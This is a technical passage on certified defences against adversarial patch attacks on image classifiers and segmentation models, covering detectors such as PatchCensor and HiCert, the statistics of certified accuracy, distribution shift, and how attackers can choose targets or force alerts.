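The proof again uses a mask that hides the patch. Suppose a patched version x′ of a certified image receives a wrong label. If the model gives the true label under this mask, the mismatch with the label for the whole of x′ triggers an alert. If the model gives a wrong label under the mask, its confidence is below τ, and the attacker cannot raise it because the mask hides everything the attacker has changed. This low confidence triggers an alert even if all the labels agree.

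In the earlier stop-sign example, the model answered "yield" when the bottom-right block was missing. If its confidence in that answer is 0.6 and τ is 0.8, HiCert certifies the image. An attacker can still change the other four answers to "yield", but the fifth answer keeps its confidence of 0.6, which reveals the attack. If the model's confidence in the fifth answer is instead 0.95, HiCert can't certify the image.

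HiCert can also certify an image that the model misclassifies. It then guarantees an alert for every patched version that the model mislabels, including the clean image itself. The bound on silent failures is therefore 1 minus the share of all images that HiCert certifies, whether or not the model classifies them correctly.

Zhou and colleagues tested HiCert on ImageNet with a 32-pixel patch. Their model was a masked autoencoder, a transformer that learned to fill in hidden parts of pictures before it learned to classify them. It has a clean accuracy of 82.5%. At τ = 0 HiCert reduces to the plain agreement check:

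| Threshold τ | Bound on silent failures | Clean alert rate | Right label and verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.7% | 24.1% | 69.3% |
| 0.5 | 18.4% | 34.9% | 61.4% |
| 0.7 | 9.9% | 46.7% | 51.5% |
| 0.8 | 6.2% | 56.5% | 42.4% |
| 0.9 | 2.5% | 86.1% | 13.7% |

Raising τ from 0 to 0.8 cuts the bound to about a fifth of its original value, but HiCert then raises an alert on more than half of all clean images. At τ = 1 it certifies every image, but the system is useless because it raises an alert on every input.

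The paper's main comparison leaves out false alerts on clean images. It gives HiCert a certified accuracy of 82.0% at τ = 0.8, just below the clean accuracy of 82.5%. Nearly half of the images in that 82.0% raise an alert when they are clean, whereas every image certified by PatchCensor also passes its check. Zhou and colleagues do report the false alerts separately, and they argue that safety-critical systems can accept many of them. That depends on what happens after an alert. A checkpoint with staff to inspect flagged bags can handle far more alerts than a car that hands control back to its driver.

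The gain also depends on the model. With τ at 0.8, the bound falls only from 35.1% to 27.3% for an ordinary vision transformer, and from 44.1% to 25.3% for ResNet, an older type of network. The masked autoencoder does much better, probably because it was trained on images with missing parts.

Some images fail certification even at τ = 0.9. When a mask covers the dial of a combination lock, the model classifies the lock as a padlock with a confidence of 0.95. A photograph labelled "flagpole" also shows a church, and when a mask hides the flag, the model predicts "church" with a confidence of 0.96. Both predictions reasonably describe what remains visible. More confident models would not remove such cases, although Zhou and colleagues suggest that multi-label classifiers might help with the second.

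The bound also depends on the kind of attack. Zhou and colleagues compared one square patch with two on 5,000 ImageNet images, keeping the total patch area at 1%. With two patches and a threshold of 0.8, the share of images without a guarantee rose from 5.9% to 9.9%. False alerts rose from 47.1% to 61.2% of correctly labelled images.

### Different meanings of clean accuracy

Comparing these detectors across papers is hard because "clean accuracy" can mean two things. Huang and colleagues ignore alerts when computing it, whereas others count a clean image as correct only if the detector gives it the right label and raises no alert.

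*PatchGuard++* evidently uses the stricter meaning. Its clean accuracy on ImageNet drops from 62.9% to 60.9% as the confidence threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and to 56.1% at 0.3. The threshold affects only alerts, not the label for the whole image, so the drop must come from clean images that trigger an alert. The PatchCensor article reports a clean accuracy of 62.96% for PatchGuard++ at every threshold, which fits the looser meaning.

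Minority Reports is a similar case. The comparison table in *PatchGuard++* lists clean accuracies of 92.4%, 90.6% and 78.8% for its three settings on CIFAR-10, while the PatchCensor article lists 92.5% for all three. The PatchCensor figures therefore don't show that the setting with the highest certified accuracy also has by far the most false alarms.

The four cells allow a fair comparison between PatchCensor and PatchGuard++. On ImageNet, PatchCensor's clean accuracy is 81.8% if alerts are ignored. If alerts count as errors, only verified images with the right label are correct, and clean accuracy falls to 67.2%, the same as certified accuracy. PatchGuard++'s 60.9% should therefore be compared with 67.2%, which reduces PatchCensor's lead from 21 points to 6. Its lead in certified accuracy is larger, at 67.2% to 39.0%, although PatchCensor also benefits from a stronger underlying model.

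Han, Xu and colleagues (2021) report that their detector, *ScaleCert*, certifies 60.4% of ImageNet images against patches covering 1% of the picture. Later comparisons give 55.4% for 2% patches. Huang and colleagues could not find a clean accuracy corresponding to its best certified accuracy. ScaleCert saves time by keeping only the most active neurons in an early layer and masking only the regions that feed them. Zhou and colleagues consider its guarantee weaker than a deterministic one, so its certified accuracy may not support the bound in the same way.

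HiCert shows that certified accuracy is similarly ambiguous, because some papers count certified images that raise an alert when clean and others do not. Reporting the percentage of images in each of the four cells, and the share of each cell that is certified, avoids both problems.

### Confidence intervals

A test set is a sample, and certified accuracy varies from sample to sample. If n images are independent draws and a share p of them is certified with the right label, the usual approximate 95% interval is

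p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For p = 67.2%, this gives about 0.4 percentage points either way with 50,000 images, 2.9 points with 1,000 and 4.1 points with 500. The smaller sample sizes are realistic, since Huang and colleagues compared several versions of their model on 1,000 random ImageNet images, and the attacks on HiCert used 500 images per dataset. With 1,000 images, a difference of a point or two between versions could easily be due to chance, unless the tester compares the versions image by image.

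A certificate needs only a lower limit, since nobody is harmed if the defence is better than stated. The exact choice is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard result for counting yes-or-no outcomes. If K of the n images are certified with the right label, the bound L is the value that solves

P(a binomial variable with n trials and success probability L is at least K) = 0.05.

In words, L is the certified accuracy at which a result as good as the observed one would still turn up 5% of the time. Any lower value would make the result even less likely. Statistical software computes L as the 5% quantile of a beta distribution with parameters K and n − K + 1. The upper bound on P(F) is then 1 − L:

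| Test images | Certified with right label | 95% interval, approximate | Exact lower bound L | Silent failures at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 33,600 | 66.8% to 67.6% | 66.9% | 33.1% |
| 1,000 | 672 | 64.3% to 70.1% | 64.7% | 35.3% |
| 500 | 336 | 63.1% to 71.3% | 63.6% | 36.4% |

The 95% describes the procedure. If many testers each drew a fresh sample and computed L, at least 95% of them would get a value no higher than the true certified accuracy.

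The exact and approximate methods nearly agree in the middle of the range but differ near 0% and 100%. If all 1,000 test images are certified with the right label, the approximate interval shrinks to a single point at 100% certified accuracy, while the exact lower bound is 0.05^(1/1000), or 99.7%. The same problem affects cells with small counts. At the largest patch size, 0.02% of the road signs are verified with a wrong label, which is two or three of the 12,630 test images.

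The calculation is valid only if the tester fixed all settings in advance. A tester who tries five values of τ on the same 1,000 images and reports the best one will tend to pick a value that did well on those images by chance. The simplest remedy is to choose τ on separate images. Alternatively, the tester can compute each of the five bounds with an error rate of 1% instead of 5%, so that all five hold together with at least 95% confidence. In the example with 672 certified images, this lowers the bound from 64.7% to 63.6%.

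### Several labels or many pixels per image

A multi-label classifier decides for each class on its list whether the image shows it, so a street scene can have the labels "car", "person" and "traffic light" at once. A single patch may make the classifier miss one object and report another that isn't there, and one yes-or-no verdict per image doesn't describe this damage well.

Jacob, Xiang and Mittal (2025), in *PatchDEMUX*, treat each class as a separate yes-or-no question and apply an existing recovery defence to each. For every test image, this divides the classes into those whose answer no patch can make wrong and those without such a guarantee. The method then assumes the worst about the classes without a guarantee:

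- A class that is present and certified counts as a true positive.
- A class that is present but not certified counts as a false negative, meaning a missed object.
- A class that is absent and not certified counts as a false positive, meaning an invented object.

Writing TP, FN and FP for the three counts, the two measures are

certified precision = TP / (TP + FP) and certified recall = TP / (TP + FN).

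Certified recall is the share of classes present in an image that the system is guaranteed to report under any allowed patch. Certified precision is a lower limit on the share of reported classes that are present. Suppose a system detects ten classes, three of which appear in an image, and the defence certifies two of the three present classes and six of the seven absent ones. Then TP = 2, FN = 1 and FP = 1, so both measures are 2/3.

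Jacob and colleagues add up the counts over all images in a dataset before dividing. If a second image shows one object and all ten classes are certified, the totals are TP = 3, FN = 1 and FP = 1, and both measures become 75%. Images with many objects therefore have more influence than images with few.

With PatchCleanser as the defence for each class, PatchDEMUX reaches an average precision of 85.3% on clean images from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, compared with 91.1% for an undefended model. Average precision summarises precision over different levels of recall. The defended system's certified average precision is 44.9%. On the smaller PASCAL VOC dataset, it reaches 92.6% on clean images and 56.0% certified.

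These certified figures may be pessimistic, because the basic count assumes the worst patch position for each class separately. Hiding the car might require a patch in one corner, and falsely adding a bicycle might require one in another, but a single patch cannot be in both places. Jacob and colleagues therefore add a second procedure that tracks the positions at which each class is vulnerable, which gives tighter bounds for a single patch.

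PatchDEMUX builds on a recovery defence, so its bounds apply to every answer the system returns. If it used a detection defence for each class instead, the same counts would bound only the errors that occur without an alert.

Segmentation produces many more answers per image, one for each pixel. The detector of Yatsura and colleagues checks each pixel's label separately, so a tester can report the share of pixels that are both certified and correctly labelled. Because this share is an average over pixels, it is not the probability that a whole image is safe. Every image could contain a small uncertified area even if 99% of all pixels were certified.

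Pixels in the same image share a scene and lighting, and often the same model error, so they should not be treated as independent test cases. If the model misclassifies a building, thousands of pixels are wrong together. The formula for independent draws ignores this and gives an interval that is too narrow. With 500 images of a million pixels each, the interval would be about 0.004 percentage points either way.

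If the average correlation between two pixels in the same image is 0.1, the 500 million pixels carry about as much information as 5,000 independent ones. At a certified share of 67.2%, the interval is then about ±1.3 percentage points, more than 300 times as wide as the interval computed by treating the pixels as independent.

The tester can remedy this by resampling whole images. The tester draws 500 images at random from the 500 test images, allowing repeats, keeps all the pixels or classes of each image together, and recomputes the measure. After a few thousand repetitions, the value that 95% of the results exceed serves as an approximate lower bound. The same method works for certified precision and recall. For an exact bound, the tester can instead count the images that meet a criterion, such as having at least 90% of their pixels certified and correctly labelled, and apply the Clopper–Pearson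 formula to that count.

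## What the certificate means when data shift or an attacker chooses the inputs

Confidence intervals account for the chance that the test sample was unusually easy or hard, but not for test images that come from a different source than the images the system receives in use, or for an attacker who chooses which images it receives.

### The assumption behind the bound

The bound on silent failures, 32.8% for PatchCensor on ImageNet, assumes that the clean image is drawn at random from the same distribution as the test images before the attacker adds a patch.

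Huang and colleagues explain how to estimate errors before deployment, on the condition that the parts of the images no attacker has touched have a similar distribution before and after deployment. As they note, statistical learning theory rests on the same assumption, but most of that theory deals with settings where nobody benefits from violating it.

*MRCert* also assumes that every input in deployment is either a clean image or a clean image with a single patch added. An image with two patches breaks this assumption. A statistical certificate needs both assumptions, whereas a per-input certificate needs only the one about patches. Per-input certificates are harder to obtain, however. MRCert provides them for 35.1% of patched ImageNet images, with patches only 16 pixels wide.

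The detection theorem still holds when the setting changes, so a clean image that passes the check has its guarantee wherever it was taken. But the share of clean images that pass changes, and the statistical certificate is a statement about that share.

### Natural shift

The patch guarantee covers some natural disturbances. Huang and colleagues point out that a patch may have any content, so a proof against the worst-case attacker also covers a blurred spot on the lens or an unfamiliar object in view, if it fits inside the allowed square. Fog, motion blur and low sun alter the whole picture, so they are not covered. A smudge also counts as the one allowed patch, so a sticker elsewhere in the picture would be a second patch, which the guarantee does not cover.

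A change in the mix of conditions alone can invalidate the percentage. Suppose a detector has a certified accuracy of 80% by day and 40% at night. On a test set with 90% daytime images, certified accuracy is 76% and the bound on silent failures is 24%. If half of winter driving is at night, certified accuracy falls to 60% and the bound rises to 40%, even though the model, camera and patch size are the same.

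Certified accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, so clean accuracy in a new setting limits how low the bound can be. If the ImageNet model's clean accuracy fell from 81.8% to 70%, the bound would be at least 30%. If certified accuracy fell in the same proportion, the bound would be 42.5%.

Even that may be optimistic, since certified accuracy can fall much faster than clean accuracy. When Huang and colleagues shrank CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 pixels to 20 and padded them back to full size, PatchCensor's clean accuracy fell from 98.8% to 96.7% and its certified accuracy fell from 88.9% to 66.6%, so an operator who monitored only clean accuracy would have missed most of the loss.

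There is little direct evidence on this loss. Huang et al. and Zhou et al. (HiCert) tested on standard datasets, not on pictures from a new camera or country, so their percentages describe those datasets. An operator elsewhere needs a fresh sample of labelled clean images from the place of use.

The alert rate can give an early warning without labels. If PatchCensor raised alerts on 26.5% of clean images in testing and raises them on 35% of inputs in use, the inputs have changed. The operator cannot tell from the rate alone whether the cause is the weather or an attacker.

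### Bounds that allow for a limited shift

A simple inequality extends the bound to other distributions. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and the new distribution give to any set of clean images. Then

P_new(F) ≤ P_old(F) + δ,

where F is again the event that some patched version of the image fails silently. For the ImageNet example, the new bound is 32.8% + δ.

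This bound is correct but rarely useful. Suppose the new camera leaves a fixed pattern in every picture, too faint for people to see. The set of pictures with that pattern has probability 0 under the old distribution and 1 under the new one, so δ is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem. It measures the least average change that would turn one collection of images into another, so a faint pattern counts as a small shift. Kumar (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, proves a lower limit on a model's accuracy that holds for every shift within a chosen Wasserstein distance, even if the shift alters some images more than others. The method randomly transforms each input, for example by changing its colours, before the model classifies it. Kumar applies it to natural changes in colour, hue, brightness and saturation, and to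 shifts that an adversary causes.

Kumar does not list patches among the applications, but combining the method with a masking detector looks possible. A tester could treat "correctly labelled and certified" as the accuracy to protect. Changes in colour and brightness act on each pixel separately, so a patch stays inside its square and the same mask still hides it. Blurring would not work in the same way, because it spreads the patch's pixels beyond the square. It is unclear whether the combined bound would be strong enough to use, since the random transformations may themselves reduce certified accuracy.

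A bound that covers data shifts only up to a chosen size doesn't help much against an attacker who selects the scene. An attacker who always picks the sign in town where the defence is weakest can cause a shift far larger than that.

### Video frames

A car camera that records 30 frames per second captures 90 frames of a stop sign that is in view for three seconds. Suppose the car acts on a label only after five verified frames in a row agree. If the frames were independent draws, the chance that all five were open to a silent failure would be at most 0.328⁵, or about 0.4%.

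But the frames show the same sign with the same sticker. If the model misclassifies the sign when a mask hides its lower corner, it will probably do so again a thirtieth of a second later. In the extreme case, all five frames have the same outcome, and the bound stays at 32.8%. A test on unrelated photographs cannot show which of the two figures is more accurate.

The sticker also fills more of the picture as the car approaches. Halving the distance doubles the sticker's width in the picture and quadruples its area, so a sticker that covers 2% of the picture at 20 metres covers 8% at 10 metres. For PatchCensor on ImageNet, that change raises the bound from 32.8% to nearly 44%. A system that first crops the picture to the sign avoids this, because the sticker then takes up the same share of every crop.

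Testers can fix this by counting each whole approach to a sign as one test, so 500 approaches give a sample size of 500, not 45,000. They record approaches to many different signs and count an approach as safe if every run of five frames contains at least one that is certified with the right label. Such a frame cannot fail silently, so the car cannot collect five wrong verified frames in a row.

### When the attacker picks the target

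Suppose a town has 100 stop signs, of which 67 are certifiable and 33 are not. The statistical certificate correctly limits the chance of a silent failure to 33% for a sign chosen at random, but an attacker who can tell the signs apart and wants only one accident will target one of the 33.

An attacker can easily tell them apart under the usual threat model, in which the attacker has the model's weights. The attacker photographs the signs and runs the defender's certification test on the pictures to get a list of candidates. HiCert needs 155 milliseconds per image, so testing 1,000 photographs takes less than three minutes.

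Even a short search changes the odds. If the attacker can choose among k independent clean images, the chance that at least one of them lacks a certificate is 1 − 0.672^k:

| Images to choose from | Chance that at least one is uncertified |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32.8% |
| 2 | 54.8% |
| 5 | 86.3% |
| 10 | 98.1% |

An uncertified image is not always open to attack, so these are upper limits, but real attacks suggest the problem is serious. Zhou and colleagues attacked the plain agreement check with several patch sizes. At every size, wrong labels passed the check on more than a quarter of all ImageNet test images. On GTSRB, a dataset of German road signs, the attacks succeeded on 6.8% to 18.8% of images, depending on the patch size. Even at a 6.8% success rate, an attacker who can choose from 20 independent signs has about a three-in-four chance of finding one on which the attack works.

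In one of the paper's examples, a security checkpoint inspects items less closely when the detector raises no alert. Zhou and colleagues found an ImageNet photograph of a revolver that, under earlier detectors, was vulnerable to an attack that changes the label without raising an alert. An attacker might want a label such as "tin-opener". Smugglers choose which gun to carry, where to put the sticker and how to lay the gun on the belt. The guns that reach such a checkpoint are therefore not a random sample, and the share of safe photographs in ImageNet gives little information about them.

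An attacker with a removable sticker or a projector can also choose when to attack. A sign may pass the check at noon and fail it at dusk, when a shadow falls across half of it, so the attacker can wait until then.

### Results by class and condition

Separate averages for each class or condition describe a particular input more closely than an overall average does. They also show how much results differ between groups, which an overall average can obscure.

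Yatsura and colleagues report both kinds of figure for their segmentation detector. For patches covering 1% of the picture, they tested it on ADE20K, a collection of scenes with 150 classes of object. On average, 63.6% of the pixels in an image are certified and correctly labelled. The picture changes when every class counts equally. For a class c, they compute

certified recall of c = certified and correctly labelled pixels of c / all pixels of c,

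with both counts taken over the whole dataset, and then average over the classes. The result is 32.6%, about half the pixel figure.

The percentage of pixels certified can differ from the average certified recall across classes because large classes contribute more pixels. Suppose 95 out of 100 pixels show road and five show a traffic sign, and the detector certifies 76 road pixels and no sign pixels. It has certified 76% of the pixels, but its certified recall is 80% for road and 0% for the sign, which averages to 40%.

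Yatsura and colleagues also average recall over "big" classes alone, such as road, building and sky, which fill more than a fifth of the pictures they appear in. For these classes, certified recall is 57.3%, compared with an ordinary recall of 70.9%. Over all classes, the figures are 32.6% and 64.5%. Small objects, such as a distant stop sign, are harder to protect because a patch can cover them completely.

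If an attacker can choose the class but not the individual image, the right bound is 1 minus the lowest certified accuracy of any class. The same applies to conditions such as rain or darkness. An operator who knows the certified accuracy for each condition can also recompute the average for a new mix of conditions, as in the winter example, without collecting new images.

The drawback is the small number of images per class. ImageNet has 50,000 validation images for 1,000 classes, or 50 per class. If 34 of the 50 are certified with the right label, the estimate for that class is 68%, but the exact lower bound at 95% confidence is only 55.5%. A tester who wants all 1,000 class bounds to hold at once has to set the error rate for each at 0.005%, which lowers the bound to about 40%. This correction is necessary when looking for the worst class, because the lowest estimate is often low partly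 by chance.

Even with figures for each class of sign, an attacker can still pick the individual sign. Where sign locations are known, an operator could photograph each sign while it is known to be clean, at several distances and times of day, and certify each photograph. Signs that fail could be handled differently, for instance by entering them in the car's map. The results would still apply only to the photographed views, but they would be about the individual sign rather than its class.

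### How far to trust a verified answer

Huang and colleagues suggest that certified accuracy indicates how far to trust a verified answer. The ImageNet figures for a 2% patch provide a test. PatchCensor verifies 73.5% of clean images, 67.2% with the right label and 6.3% with a wrong one. Without any attacks, 8.6% of verified answers are therefore wrong (6.3/73.5).

Now suppose that an attacker patches a share a of the inputs, without selecting them by content. In the worst case that the theorem allows, the attacker gets a wrong label verified on every image outside the 67.2% and forces an alert on every image within it. An untouched input is verified with probability 73.5%, as before. A patched input is verified with probability 32.8%, always with a wrong label. The share of verified answers that are wrong is then

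(6.3(1 − a) + 32.8a) / (73.5(1 − a) + 32.8a).

The table also gives the result for an attacker who leaves the certified images alone. All its figures are worst cases calculated from the two published percentages. They are not measurements, and Huang and colleagues do not report them.

| Inputs attacked | Verified, of all inputs | Verified and wrong, of all inputs | Wrong, of verified answers | Wrong, of verified answers, without forced alerts |
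|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.5% | 6.3% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| 1% | 73.1% | 6.6% | 9.0% | 8.9% |
| 10% | 69.4% | 9.0% | 12.9% | 11.8% |
| 50% | 53.2% | 19.6% | 36.8% | 22.5% |
| 100% | 32.8% | 32.8% | 100% | 32.8% |

The statistical certificate holds in every row because silent failures never exceed 32.8% of all inputs, but in the last row every verified answer is wrong. The certificate bounds wrong verified answers as a share of all inputs, whereas a user who receives a verified answer wants to know what share of verified answers are wrong. An attacker can raise that share by reducing the number of correct verified answers as well as by adding wrong ones.

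Certified accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how far to trust a verified answer. With no attacks, 91.4% of verified answers are right, well above the certified accuracy of 67.2%. In the worst case, the share that are right falls to 67.2% when the attacker patches about 45% of the inputs, and beyond that point certified accuracy overstates their reliability. To know how far to trust a verified answer, the user would have to know how common attacks are, which tests on clean images cannot measure.

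A better detector slows the decline. When half of all inputs are attacked, the same worst-case calculation gives an error rate among verified answers of 14.7% for HiCert at a threshold of 0.8 and 35.0% for the plain agreement check on the same model. But if the attacker patches every input, the worst case is 100% for both, because every answer that passes the check is then a silent failure, however few there are.

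How far a result can be trusted also depends on which label the system returns. Zhou and colleagues show a 50 km/h sign that the model labels correctly without a mask but labels "100 km/h" under some masks. A patched version of this sign passes the agreement check as "100 km/h". In a hypothetical region, there are 1,000 signs for 50 km/h and 40 for 100 km/h. When the signs are clean, the detector labels them all correctly and either verifies or flags each one. If all 40 signs for 100 km/h pass, and an attacker patches ten vulnerable signs for 50 km/h so that they pass as "100 km/h", the attack affects less than 1% of all signs. However, 10 of the 50 signs verified as "100 km/h", or 20%, are now wrong.

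### Whose error it is

Huang and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the model, not the attacker. But the attacker's choice of location determines which masked error matters, as in the stop-sign example.

The geometry of PatchCensor's masks shows how much an attacker gains by choosing the patch's position. On a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch has 193 × 193 = 37,249 possible positions. The defence uses 144 masks, each 48 pixels wide. Suppose the model labels a clean image correctly under every mask except one, which is away from the image's edges. A silent failure then requires a patch that no other mask hides completely, because with the patch hidden, the model would give the true label. Only 15 × 15 = 225 positions, or 0.6% of the total, meet this condition.

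A leaf landing on the picture at random would hit one of these positions about once in 165 times, and even then its appearance would have to change all the other predictions to the same wrong label. An attacker with access to the model picks one of the 225 positions every time and optimises the content.

### Forced alerts

The detection theorem limits wrong labels that pass without an alert, but it does not limit the number of alerts. Xiang and colleagues criticized Minority Reports for this, since an attacker can make the system raise an alert and withhold its answer every time.

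Forcing an alert is generally much easier than causing a silent failure. For a 32-pixel patch, PatchCensor compares 144 masked predictions with the prediction for the whole image. A silent failure requires all 145 predictions to agree on a wrong label, but a single disagreement triggers an alert. On a certified stop sign, any patch that changes the whole-image prediction triggers one, because the prediction with the patch masked is still "stop".

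Certified accuracy therefore sets no minimum on how often a detector gives a usable answer under attack. A tester could rule out forced alerts on an image only by proving that no patch can change any of the predictions the check compares. Such a proof would be a recovery guarantee for the underlying model, and ordinary classifiers do not have one.

Xiang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car with no human driver to take over. If such a car stops whenever it can't verify a sign, a sticker by a motorway can stop traffic. Even at a staffed checkpoint, an attacker who puts stickers on many harmless bags can create a queue.

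Forced alerts are also hard to notice where false alerts are common. If an attacker patches 1% of the inputs and every patched input raises an alert, PatchCensor's alert rate on ImageNet rises from 26.5% to 27.2%. Over 1,000 inputs, chance alone typically moves the rate by 1.4 points in either direction.

The fallback also needs protection. If an alert passes the decision to an older classifier without a patch defence, an attacker can use one sticker to both trigger the alert and fool that classifier.

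## Certifying a single input, and estimating how often it will succeed

A masking detector cannot rule out a silent failure on the image it receives, because one step of its proof concerns the clean image, which the detector does not have access to. Certified recovery can avoid this problem. In an appendix to their segmentation paper, Yatsura and colleagues show that a recovery proof run on the received image also covers the clean image it came from.

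### The symmetry argument

Suppose the system receives an image z, which is either a clean image x or a patched version of it. If an attacker made z by changing pixels inside one square of x, then changing the same pixels back turns z into x. The original pixels are just another possible content for a patch in that square. In symbols,

if z ∈ A(x), then x ∈ A(z).

The system runs the recovery proof on z as if z were a clean test image. If the proof succeeds, every image in A(z) receives the same label as z. The unseen x is one of those images, so g(x) = g(z). The system can issue this per-input certificate without locating the patch or detecting whether there is one.

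The proof must not require the true label, because an incoming image is unlabelled. Voting defences meet this condition because their test depends only on the size of the lead. In the earlier example with 32 strips, a lead of more than 16 votes is always enough. If an incoming image gets 25 votes for "cat" and 7 for "dog", removing a patch cannot overturn the lead of 18, so the defence would also label the clean image "cat".

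The argument holds only if z differs from x by at most one patch of limited size. If an attacker attaches two stickers, removing one leaves the other in place, and x may no longer be in A(z). The system can then certify a label that the clean image would not have received. Suppose the clean image has 23 votes for "cat" and 9 for "dog". Two patches that touch different strips can switch 16 votes, which leaves 7 for "cat" and 25 for "dog". The lead is again 18, and the system certifies "dog". A single oversized sticker, or one whose shadow falls outside the allowed square, can have the same effect.

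The certificate also proves only that the two labels are the same, not that they are correct. If the defence mislabels the clean image, a patched version can carry the same wrong label with a valid certificate. Zhou and colleagues warn in *MRCert* that attackers could exploit this. But a certified wrong label requires a clean image that the defence already gets wrong, which leads to a simple bound:

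P(some patched version of x gets a wrong label with a certificate) ≤ 1 − clean accuracy.

Here clean accuracy means the accuracy of the recovery defence g, not of the underlying model. As with the bound for detectors, x is a random draw from the test distribution. A valid per-input certificate rules out the mud turtle case, in which a patch changed a correct label to a wrong one that passed verification.

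### Why certified accuracy does not predict success on attacked inputs

A clean image can count towards certified accuracy even though an attacker can prevent the system from certifying its patched versions. The votes in the 32-strip example show how. As before, "cat" wins ties against "dog", so a lead of 16 is enough for it:

| Votes on the clean image | Votes after the worst patch | Label after the patch | Certificate for the patched image |
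|---|---|---|---|
| cat 24, dog 8 | cat 16, dog 16 | cat | no, the lead is 0 |
| cat 28, dog 4 | cat 20, dog 12 | cat | no, the lead is 8 |
| cat 32, dog 0 | cat 24, dog 8 | cat | yes, the lead is 16 |

All three clean images count as certified, and the defence returns the right label for each patched version. But in the first two rows, the system cannot prove that the label is right, because the patch reduces the lead below what the system needs to rule out a further change. The clean image needs twice the usual lead to keep the certificate under every attack. In this small example, that means a unanimous vote.

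How often certificates survive depends on the worst patch for each image. Yatsura and colleagues point out that a tester cannot simply simulate this worst case by attacking a clean dataset. Another attack might still remove a certificate that survived the first.

### Counting with two patches

Yatsura and colleagues instead propose a test on clean images that allows for two patches. They define A²(x) as the set of images that an attacker can make by patching x and then patching the result, with each patch chosen independently. If a defence gives every image in A²(x) the same label, the per-input guarantee holds for any patched version x′ of x, because all images in A(x′) belong to A²(x).

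Conversely, if the guarantee holds for every x′ in A(x), then each set A(x′) has a single label, and all of these sets share the same label because they all contain x. Robustness to two patches is therefore exactly the property the tester needs to establish. The result is still a lower bound, because a proof can fail on a robust image. Yatsura and colleagues note that the same reasoning works for attacks that change every pixel slightly, where the tester doubles the allowed size of the change instead of adding a second patch.

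Round-trip certified accuracy is the share of clean test images that are correctly labelled and whose patched versions would all receive the clean label and a per-input certificate. It is a statistical estimate of how often the system will be able to issue certificates. A shift in the data or an attacker who chooses which images to attack can make the estimate wrong, but neither invalidates a certificate already issued. No allowed patch can stop the system from certifying the images counted, so this metric, unlike certified detection, also sets a minimum on usable answers under attack.

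For segmentation, Yatsura and colleagues divide the picture into blocks and use K masks that each hide most of it, with each block visible under exactly one mask. As in their detector, a model fills in the hidden parts before the segmentation. A vote across the K segmentations decides each pixel's label. Let T be the largest number of masks whose visible parts a patch can touch. If the blocks form columns as wide as the patch, the patch can straddle two columns, so T = 2.

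When all K votes for a pixel agree, one patch changes at most T of them. The original label keeps its majority if K ≥ 2T + 1. With N patches, the attacker can change up to NT votes, and the condition becomes

K ≥ 2NT + 1.

With T = 2, this gives five masks for one patch and nine for two. A unanimous vote of five can fall to 3 to 2 after one patch and to 1 to 4 after a second. A unanimous vote of nine can fall to 7 to 2 and then to 5 to 4. However, each mask shows only about 1/K of the picture, so going from five masks to nine cuts the visible part from about a fifth to about a ninth.

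The published algorithm certifies a pixel only when all votes agree. If a patch changes even one vote, that test fails on the attacked image, although the two-patch proof shows that another patch would not change the label. Requiring a lead of more than 2T votes instead would solve this. At 7 to 2 the lead is 5 and 2T = 4, so the system could certify the pixel.

Yatsura and colleagues tested the two-patch count on what they call a toy example, with patches that cover 0.1% of the picture. On ADE20K, 42.0% of pixels were correctly labelled and certified, compared with 28.2% on COCO-Stuff-10K, another collection of everyday scenes. The ordinary one-patch count gave 46.2% on ADE20K for a patch with five times the area. Averaged over classes instead of pixels, certified recall in the two-patch test was only 9.2% on ADE20K and 11.1% on COCO-Stuff-10K.

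The defence also gives much worse segmentations when there is no attack. On ADE20K, the mean intersection over union between predicted and true regions drops from 53.1% for the unprotected model to 19.7% for the defended one. A per-input certificate guarantees the label that the defended system gives the clean image, so it is less useful when those labels are often wrong.

### Why double masking cannot certify an attacked input

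The symmetry argument applies to any recovery proof, including Xiang and colleagues' double masking. If their test succeeds on an incoming image, the certificate is valid. But the test normally fails when a patch has changed the model's label for the whole image.

Xiang and colleagues certify an image by comparing its two-mask predictions with the true label. For incoming images of unknown origin, Zhou and colleagues replace the true label with the model's label for the whole image, as Huang and colleagues do in PatchCensor. Let f(z) be the model's label for an image z, and let f(z | m, n) be its label when masks m and n cover parts of z. The test certifies z if f(z | m, n) = f(z) for every pair of masks, including pairs that use the same mask twice.

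Suppose the clean image x passes this test and a patched version x′ has a different whole-image label, so f(x′) ≠ f(x). Zhou and colleagues prove that x′ then fails the test. Let m be a mask that hides the patch.

1. f(x′ | m) = f(x | m), because the two images are identical under m.
2. f(x | m) = f(x), because x passed the test.
3. f(x) ≠ f(x′), because the patch changed the label.

Together these give f(x′ | m) ≠ f(x′), so x′ fails with a single mask. Double masking still returns the right label for x′, but without a proof that the label is right. Adding masks does not help. A version of double masking built for two patches needs up to four masks, and its test on x′ still compares the masked predictions with a label that the attacker has changed.

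The proof relies on the comparison with f(z), but double masking does not require it. In *CrossCert*, Zhou and colleagues state the condition without it, requiring only that all two-mask predictions agree. An attacked image can pass this looser test if the patch fools the model only when nothing is masked. But the masks that hide the patch still give the clean label, so the attacker can block the certificate by changing one of the other masked predictions.

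The result also assumes that the clean image passes. If it doesn't, an attacked version with a changed label may pass. Suppose a patch makes the model label a stop sign "yield" under every pair of masks, so the system certifies "yield". By the symmetry argument, double masking must then return "yield" for the clean sign too, even if the model alone labels the unmasked sign "stop". The certificate is valid, and the error lowers the defence's clean accuracy.

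Whether a defence can certify individual inputs depends on more than whether it performs detection or recovery. Voting and double masking are both recovery methods, and certified accuracy gives a statistical guarantee for both. But only voting can regularly certify inputs that an attacker has changed, because its test can succeed while some votes are wrong.

### How MRCert uses up to four masks

MRCert is the attempt by Zhou and colleagues to add per-input certificates to masking-based recovery. To certify an attacked image x′, it has to return the same label for every image in A(x′), and some of these differ from the clean image by two patches. MRCert therefore handles images differently depending on how many patches they appear to contain. It assigns a label to an incoming image z in up to four steps:

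1. It applies every pair of masks. If all the predictions equal f(z), it returns f(z).
2. Otherwise, it looks for a mask whose prediction stays the same under any two further masks. If there is one, it returns that prediction.
3. Otherwise, it looks for two different masks whose joint prediction stays the same under any two further masks, and returns that prediction.
4. If all of this fails, it returns f(z).

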